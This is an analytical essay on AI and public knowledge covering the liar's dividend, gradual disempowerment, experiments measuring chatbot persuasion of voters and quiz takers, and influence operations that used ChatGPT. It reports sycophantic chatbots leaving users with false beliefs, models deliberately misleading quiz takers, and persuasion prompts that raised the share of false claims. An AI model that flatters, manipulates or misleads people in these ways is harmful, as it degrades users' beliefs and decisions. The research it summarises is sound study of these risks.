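Convincing fakes can harm people who never see one. If a real recording shows a minister taking a bribe, he can claim that AI made it, and voters who know how good fakes have become may believe him. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, distinguishes it from ordinary deception because suspicion of deepfakes makes people reject something true rather than accept something false. Although the minister is a kind of attacker, he doesn't need to use AI, so no test of a model's abilities would detect what he does.

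Labels on AI content may not solve the problem. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), a review of research on AI misinformation, reports that disclosing AI authorship generally makes content seem less trustworthy. If that happens regardless of quality, people could learn to discount accurate material too. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice influenced people about as much when they thought an AI had written it. Labels might therefore reduce trust without giving people much protection.

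This mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is hard to measure. Researchers would need to show that people now reject more genuine recordings than they did before AI fakes became common, and that AI is the reason. Trust in governments and news organisations can fall for many other reasons, including their own conduct.

### How small harms could add up

Even if each of these effects is small, together they might leave a society unable to deal with a crisis. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect its sources of reliable information. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, they argue that democracies need it to act together in a pandemic or on climate change. They identify several threats that predate modern chatbots, including competition for attention, closed communities that reject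 challenges to their views, and the difficulty of judging whether a source is trustworthy.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, makes a more unusual argument for treating this as a global catastrophic risk. Society may need better public knowledge than before because it faces harder crises, so the risk could grow even if public knowledge isn't in a terrible state and doesn't get much worse. A town can survive some confusion about whom to believe if it has a week's warning of a flood, but not if it has two hours'. This makes the theory easier to defend, although someone still has to establish how much epistemic security is enough. Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) applies the idea to current threats, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* describes the expert workshops behind it. The workshops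 developed hypothetical crises, which can reveal weak points but can't show how likely such crises are.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until one shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices have worn down trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information turn on each other instead of cooperating.

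A catastrophe list would cover the cyberattack in this scenario. But a developer would presumably estimate the damage to today's society, where most people would follow emergency instructions. If Kasirzadeh is right, the same attack could be far more destructive in a society where people no longer trusted those instructions. Gradual harm would therefore matter even to someone who cared only about the risks in SB 53.

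Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own civilisation without any AI system planning to take over. Their argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and governments currently serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and make choices, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
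3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence over the systems.
4. AI may also pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people lose the power to change course.

Public knowledge belongs mainly to what Kulveit and colleagues call culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could survive even if it ruined those communities, and it could spread faster than people learn to recognise it.

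### Whether people would correct the damage

The weakest premise of both accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment is that harm builds up faster than people correct it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include feedback that worsens the damage but leave out feedback that would limit it. People organise against technologies they dislike, and they often resist when they feel pressured. A society might respond to unreliable chatbots with new laws, different habits or a return to sources it trusts.

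Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies profiting from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken resistance. That could happen, but companies selling other harmful products have also had money and influence, and some eventually faced strict regulation.

The Claude conversations offer limited evidence that people seem to correct mistakes that quickly hurt them but keep comfortable ones. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and soon regretted it. Users rated such conversations worse than average. But they gave better ratings than average to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief, and most of those users continued to believe it.

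Friends, doctors and journalists may still notice what the user doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. If flattery steadily hardened people's views, we would expect frequent users to move less, although they may differ from other users in other ways. A proper test of accumulation would follow the same people for years, which none of these studies did. For now, accumulation is most plausible for beliefs that people rarely get to check against experience, such as those behind a grudge or a conspiracy theory.

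### Objections to a legal duty

A rule on gradual harm would need a baseline. A regulator could reasonably compare a chatbot with a wise friend, a search engine or no help at all, and the sycophancy experiments show how much the answer depends on that choice. Setting a baseline is harder for a whole society. If the share of people who trust newspapers fell from 40% to 30%, AI would be only one possible cause, along with politics, social media and the newspapers themselves. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point.

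Chatbots often improve people's decisions, so a badly designed rule could also leave people less well informed. The most drastic remedy comes from the knowledge-collapse model, which, according to a summary published by MIT, supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The cap would preserve people's reasons to learn, but some would get worse medical or financial advice today to protect a stock of knowledge that may not be in danger. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible, and a government would probably struggle to defend it to patients who got a wrong diagnosis because of it.

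Enforcement may be the hardest problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many participants and no single defining event, and concludes that society would have to do much of the work of managing it after models are in use. If five companies' chatbots each flattered their users a little and public debate slowly got worse, a court could not easily decide which company had broken a duty to prevent this, or when.

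This objection is strong against a duty to prevent gradual harm but much weaker against a duty to measure and report it, because a company either publishes an honest measurement by the deadline or doesn't. SB 53 already imposes duties of this kind for catastrophic risks. A legislature could require developers to report how often their models side with people who are in the wrong, and it wouldn't first have to prove that those answers damage society.

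### Monitoring instead of thresholds

People who want action on gradual harm mostly want governments to watch for change over time. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies, each responsible for a sector, that would share data and look for problems that reinforce each other. She compares them to financial regulators, who watch for weaknesses across many banks as well as in each one. The oversight bodies would work alongside central oversight of the most advanced models, so her proposal would add to existing risk lists rather than replace them.

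Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, how much widely read or watched content AI produces and how common close relationships between people and AI are. They also want more tests of AI models' ability to influence people emotionally. The knowledge-collapse model supports improving how people share and pool what they know, which is less restrictive than an accuracy cap. Governments could, for example, fund public reference works or open forums, which would be worthwhile even if the model turned out to be wrong.

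Good monitoring would also require better access to data. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that others could compare chatbots from different companies, but outside researchers can't apply them to conversations they don't have. Their study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether someone's beliefs changed over months. Following people for that long would produce an intimate record of their lives. Researchers could study volunteers, or companies could run the analysis and let independent auditors check it. But volunteers might differ from other users, and auditors would need enough access to tell whether the company had left anything out.

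Monitoring alone does not determine when anyone has to act. A regulator could watch a measure of sycophancy worsen for ten years without ever having grounds to require a company to change its model. Kasirzadeh wants the oversight bodies she proposes to detect when accumulated disruptions approach a critical threshold, but she does not say where that threshold lies.

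## How much AI models change beliefs in experiments

The case for listing manipulation as a severe risk would be weak if chatbots could barely change anyone's mind. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, usually by asking how much they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a chatbot for a few minutes.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had about 77,000 participants in the UK and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for one side of an issue. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, the chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

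### What a shift of ten points means

Suppose 100 people rate the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 to 100 for agreement, and the average rises from 45 to 55. Everyone may have moved by ten points, or 20 people may have moved by 50 points while the rest stayed put. Someone who goes from 10 to 20 still opposes the power stations, but someone who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides. So a ten-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their minds, let alone that 10% will vote differently.

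The size of an effect also depends on the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. The conversation moved people by about 10.5 points relative to the control group, but by only 3.6 points relative to the written message. The first figure measures the chatbot's total influence, while the second is closer to uplift, since a propagandist without a chatbot could still distribute written messages. In this test, however, a model also wrote the message.

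A control group that talks to nobody can mislead, because people may change their answers after a pleasant chat on any topic. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a stricter control, in which participants discuss an unrelated topic with the model, so its arguments can't explain any change in their ratings. For example, a participant might rate the statement "Social media are making people stupid" but talk to the model about whether dogs are better than cats.

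When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after one short conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on their beliefs remained. A shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

### Model size, training and prompts

Larger models were more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues gave them the same training for conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points. But among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

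An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, moved people by only 8.6 points. In a head-to-head test, the two versions differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that using a hundred times as much computing power as the largest models they tested would add only 3.2 points. Changes a company makes to a model after the initial training can therefore matter more than a very large increase in size.

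To make Llama, Meta's open model, more persuasive, the researchers also trained two versions of it to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made no significant difference. It worked better to have Llama draft at least 12 replies at each turn and use the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The second model had been trained on about 56,000 conversations to make these predictions.

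Filtering added 2.3 points on average. It raised the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for filtering to make much difference.

A few words of instruction had about as large an effect. Opinion moved by 8.3 points when the researchers told models only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when they told the models to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques known from political campaigning moved opinion less than the instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and talks about personal experience.

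Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and political party.

### More claims, less accuracy

The methods that worked best all made models produce more factual claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tested.

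Many of the extra claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also much less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor.

The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. The chatbot would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average condition.

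False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims, and a developer might be able to reduce it without making the model much less persuasive. The imitation training, for example, made Llama more accurate and left its persuasiveness about the same.

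Someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes can't check most of them, and she may come away with several false beliefs about a policy even if it was the true claims that changed her mind.

### Voters before real elections

People may change their opinion about housing policy more easily than their choice of president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could shift the presidential preferences of 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, then talked to either a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot. Afterwards, the two groups were 2.9 points apart. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of about ten points.

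The gaps in Lin and colleagues' study are between people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so each chatbot produced only part of the gap. In Poland, the chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki moved people 5.2 points from where they had started, about half of the 9.9-point gap. Hackenburg and colleagues' study compares people who talked to a chatbot with people who did not, so a ten-point effect there represents about twice as much persuasion by a single chatbot as a ten-point gap in Lin and colleagues' study.

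Chatbots had more influence on people who opposed the candidate the chatbot was promoting. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong prior view, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up nearly 23 points from those whose chatbot argued against it. Voters had probably heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump, so the chatbot's arguments were more likely to be new to them.

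When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. These results from other countries support Hackenburg and colleagues' main finding, but they aren't a fully independent replication because Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both studies.

Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the US, also changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). He added that intentions are not the same as votes. The net gain for a candidate could be smaller than these figures suggest. In Canada, support for Mark Carney rose by 5 percentage points among people who talked to the chatbot supporting him.

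Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Rand told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. This comparison somewhat overstates chatbots' advantage, because Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still spent about eight minutes with it, whereas an advertisement takes a few seconds and reaches people who never asked for it.

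Lin and colleagues' evidence that these effects last is weaker than Hackenburg and colleagues'. They asked the American participants again more than a month later, and people whose preference had moved during the conversation had kept about a third of that movement. But when they compared the two groups directly, the remaining difference in preference was too small to distinguish from chance. They argue that the experiment had too few people to detect such a small difference this way, and their simulations support this. The one-third estimate assumes that nothing else caused both the immediate change and the later one, which is plausible over eight minutes but not certain.

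Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. The accuracy scores call for some caution because the AI checker that produced them didn't always separate opinion from error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mainly because it judged the passage subjective and biased, and the same score to one praising Trump's integrity, partly for the same reason.

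### Models against human persuaders

A model that persuades better than a leaflet may still persuade no better than a person. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who was paid for persuading them to choose a particular answer. For about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Quiz takers also earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

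People chose the answer Claude argued for 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was largest when the persuader was trying to mislead, which Claude did successfully in 46% of cases and humans in 35%. These figures overstate the persuaders' effect, because people working alone got about 30% of answers wrong. Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the humans' did.

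This is evidence that Claude could beat motivated amateurs, but it is less clear that it could beat professionals. The human persuaders came from an online research panel and typed about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. A trained salesperson with more time might have done better. Liu and colleagues link part of Claude's advantage to words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely".

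Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question. After people had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its advice less often, but they didn't become more suspicious of human persuaders in the same way. This suspicion could protect people less outside the laboratory. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to catch it, but a propagandist could have a model tell the truth on most subjects and mislead people on one.

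In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, Liu and colleagues found that the model was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. They reused the human figures from the first experiment, so this comparison is less reliable.

When Claude instead argued for correct answers, quiz takers' accuracy rose from 70% to 82%. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had similarly found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A model may use much the same ability to correct false beliefs as to create them, so a high persuasion score doesn't by itself show that a model is harmful.

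Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used a debate instead of a quiz. They assigned each of 900 participants a side to argue on a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and either GPT-4 or another person as an opponent. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics.

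Personalised GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%, compared with an ordinary human debater. If two debaters start with equal chances, the odds are 1 to 1, and an 81% increase makes them 1.81 to 1, or a 64% chance. Salvi and colleagues therefore reported that personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Neither 64% nor 81% is the share of participants it persuaded.

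GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was 0.36 points on the study's five-point scale, equivalent to nine points on a 100-point scale. Part of this advantage arose because people who debated a human tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue, while those who debated GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

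| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 77,000 in the UK | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,306 in the US; 1,530 in Canada; 2,118 in Poland | Chatbot for the opposing candidate | Gaps of 2.9, 10.0 and 9.9 points | About a third in the US, measured indirectly |
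| Liu and colleagues | 888 quiz takers | Paid human persuaders | 68% chose Claude's answer; 60% chose the human's | Not measured |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 debaters | Human debater without personal data | 81% higher odds for personalised GPT-4 | Not measured |

### Conflicting results on personalisation

Salvi and colleagues' original article was the best-known evidence that personal data makes a model much more persuasive. It reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% loss to a 128% gain. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, accept that this comparison can't establish that personalisation helped. GPT-4 with personal data still outperformed human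 debaters.

After the correction, the studies no longer conflict much, and a small benefit from personalisation would fit all their results. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small benefit and found one of less than half a point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues' chatbots did slightly worse without personalisation, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to individual Americans were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

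*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that personal data might add so little because models can persuade people without planning around what those people know and want. One of its experiments tested this on people choosing between policy proposals, but the researchers assigned the participants their values, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and real convictions may work differently.

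These experiments don't rule out a larger effect from more detailed personal data. They gave models a few facts about a person or a short statement of opinion, whereas a commercial chatbot might have months of private conversations. The experiments also measured only the added effect of this information. Even without it, a chatbot can respond to what someone says during a conversation.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The second result is more reliable because the study was far larger. The conversations also differed, since Argyle and colleagues used interaction to encourage people to think an issue through, while many of Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued as hard as they could.

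### Conflicting results on newer and larger models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies that compared models with people. It found no significant difference between families of models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but it had only three to five results for each family, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Much of the disagreement between the earlier studies came from differences in their settings, such as the subject and the form of the conversation.

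*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports more recent tests, which used the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework and involved conversations on nine controversial topics. More capable models shifted participants' opinions more, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were especially persuasive. Weaker models often strengthened the opinion they were supposed to change.

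This finding is compatible with that of Hackenburg and colleagues. They measured size by computing power, which is only one influence on a model's capability. Companies also improve models through further training, where Hackenburg and colleagues found the largest differences between leading models. A new model could therefore be much more persuasive than the last one without being larger.

The newest models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study date from spring 2025, so its figures may be too low for the models people use in late 2026. They could also be too high for some of those models, since a developer can train a model to be less pushy or more careful with facts. Model size alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the figures are too low or too high for a given model.

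### What each side can claim

Supporters of listing manipulation in frontier AI rules can fairly claim that models measurably change political opinions in several countries, and that part of the change lasts at least a month. They can also point to an update that made GPT-4o both more persuasive and less accurate. People outside the company could learn this only by running an experiment, which is a good reason to require tests of each important version, including updates that use no more computing power than the previous version.

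Opponents can fairly reply that none of these models comes close to the near-irresistible persuasion at the top of OpenAI's 2023 scale. Even when Claude argued for a wrong answer, most quiz takers chose the right one. Participants in the political experiments could also change their answers without consequences, and moving someone 26 points on a survey about taxes is much easier than persuading her to give away her savings. However, these results do not establish an upper limit on persuasion, and the advantage of reasoning models is some evidence that persuasiveness is still rising.

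The small Llama model raises a problem for any rule limited to frontier models. Training it took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, yet with filtered replies it was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model on a private computer, where the safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude would have no effect. But the model that filtered the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, further trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A frontier developer could therefore still hinder this method by watching for customers who train its models to score persuasion.

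These experiments mostly tested persuasion in general, apart from Liu and colleagues' wrong-answer questions and Google DeepMind's separate study of manipulative techniques. The persuasion scores, like OpenAI's old grades, don't distinguish honest arguments from made-up claims, so a developer assessing manipulation would also have to examine what the model told people.

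## Whether belief change in experiments becomes large-scale harm

Researchers who test persuasion usually pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a propagandist has to find people who will listen. Political scientists treat reaching voters and persuading them as separate problems, because a voter must receive a message before she can accept or reject it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all research on AI and political persuasion leaves out the problem of reaching voters, so it may greatly overestimate the threat to democracies.

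For persuasive conversations to swing an election, a campaign has to reach many voters and get them to engage. The conversations have to change some minds, and the change has to last until election day, even if voters hear the other side in the meantime. Those voters then have to act on their new views. The campaign loses people at every step, so a strong laboratory result can still mean a small effect nationally.

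### Reach and willingness to engage

Chen and colleagues tested these first two steps by buying advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. They then ran an advertisement that offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, the hypothetical consultant who held private conversations with two million Californians would have to show his advertisement to about 226 million people, several times the state's population.

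Getting people's attention costs far more than generating arguments. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that a model could debate every resident of a town of just under 50,000 people for about $50, assuming all of them were reachable online. Chen and colleagues paid between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation, depending on how they recruited people. At those prices, conversations with the whole town would cost between $120,000 and $184,000. A propagandist could avoid buying advertisements by having the model reply to people's posts, but the model would then reach only people who post and answer its replies.

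CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that US political campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Voters don't have to look for a chatbot to receive these texts, though they still have to reply. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

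Companies that run chatbots already have an audience, but few of their users ask about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on an October survey of 5,273 adults. About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the 2026 elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 5% to 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of those asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for.

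More people see AI answers without asking a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. Reaching voters is therefore much easier for a developer that slants its own model, or for someone who gets a falsehood into the model's sources, than for a customer who has to recruit every voter.

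### Size of effect and cost per persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with the methods campaigns already use, in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each immediately raised support by about 13 percentage points. The second compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

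For each person exposed, the models were therefore about as persuasive as an ordinary advertisement. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. The researchers also told them to listen and build rapport, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade best when told to supply facts. A newer model or a better prompt might have beaten the advertisements.

Advertisements persuade people much less outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life, where nobody has to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They also cite a 2018 review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

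From these figures, Chen and colleagues estimated that it costs $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that the advertisements would keep only 1% of their laboratory effect, the lowest answer any expert gave, but that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. If the advertisements kept the median 14%, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Determining which method is cheaper would require testing chatbots in a real campaign.

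The estimates of scale also favour existing methods. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes, even on the pessimistic assumption of 1%. Prolific, the research platform that supplied the cheapest conversations, had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but warned that this could change as models improve and more people use them. They tested only one conversation per person, and someone might trust a chatbot more after months of daily use.

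### Persistence, counter-arguments and action

When Chen and colleagues questioned participants in the first experiment again five weeks later, about 5 percentage points of the original 13-point effect remained, or 38%. On a broader index of three questions about benefits for immigrants, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained. The 38% figure is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month. How long a propagandist needs the effect to last depends on timing, and a few hours is enough if the model talks to voters the night before an election.

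Participants in these experiments usually heard one side, but voters hear several. Bengio and colleagues suggest that competing viewpoints could limit the influence of any single source. If opposing campaigns used equally persuasive AI models and reached the same voters, much of the effect on the election result would cancel out, although voters might still acquire false beliefs from both.

Chatbots can supply the counter-argument themselves. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They may therefore be more help to a voter who asks about an old rumour of rigged voting machines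 than to one who asks whether a new video is real.

There is little evidence on whether changed beliefs lead to changed actions. Bengio and colleagues cite one study from outside the laboratory, which estimated that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written without it. AI text can therefore affect decisions that cost money, but a company's decision to settle a complaint is very different from a voter's choice of government.

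A campaign can change what people do without changing what they believe. *Tailored Truths* observes that turnout in US local council elections is only about 15%, so getting likely supporters to vote is far easier than converting opponents. Discouraging the other side's supporters might work similarly, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss both effects.

### How many votes a campaign could change

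A simple calculation, using assumed numbers for illustration, shows how these steps combine. Suppose 10 million people plan to vote, and a campaign gets 5% of them, or 500,000 people, into a conversation with its model. The conversations produce a 2-point shift, meaning that 2 in every 100 of these people, or 10,000 in total, change how they intend to vote. If 40% of those 10,000 stick to the change until election day, the campaign has changed 4,000 votes, or 0.04% of all votes.

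| Assumption changed | Voters reached | Shift | Retained | Changed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 5% | 2 points | 40% | 4,000 |
| Model twice as persuasive | 5% | 4 points | 40% | 8,000 |
| Low reach | 0.9% | 2 points | 40% | 720 |
| High reach | 50% | 2 points | 40% | 40,000 |
| Low persistence | 5% | 2 points | 10% | 1,000 |
| Full persistence | 5% | 2 points | 100% | 10,000 |
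| Low reach and low persistence | 0.9% | 2 points | 10% | 180 |
| High reach and full persistence | 50% | 2 points | 100% | 100,000 |

The low figure for reach is the response rate to Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement, as if the whole electorate had seen it. The high figure is roughly the share of US adults who use chatbots, so it represents an extreme case in which developers slanted every chatbot and every user discussed the election with one.

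The calculation multiplies persuasiveness by reach, so doubling either has the same effect, but reach is far more uncertain. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared differed in persuasiveness by a little over a third, while the two assumptions about reach differ more than fiftyfold. With the same model and the same 2-point shift, the result ranges from 180 to 100,000 votes. Before release, a developer can estimate the shift, at least under laboratory conditions, but it can't observe how many voters a future customer will reach, how close to the election the conversations will happen or what the other side will say.

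Whether 4,000 votes matter depends on how close the race is. If all 4,000 people switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 8,000, which would decide very few elections of this size. The calculation also leaves out damage that doesn't appear in the vote count, such as lies that voters believe but don't act on.

### Influence operations reported by developers and governments

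AI companies and governments have documented real campaigns, but they mostly report what the operators did because the effects are much harder to measure. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that both used ChatGPT alongside older methods.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who seem to have written much of what the centre published. ChatGPT helped the operators forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian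 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, including reprints, at about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

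The articles reached more people than the comments because real publications already had readers. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though not all of them necessarily read the article. Some of the Russian operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, but nobody has shown how many people believed them. OpenAI judged that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

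These findings fit the pattern that Bengio and colleagues described in February 2026. Earlier investigations by AI companies had found little evidence that people widely shared the content these operations produced. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated, though that figure would be too low if some AI content went undetected.

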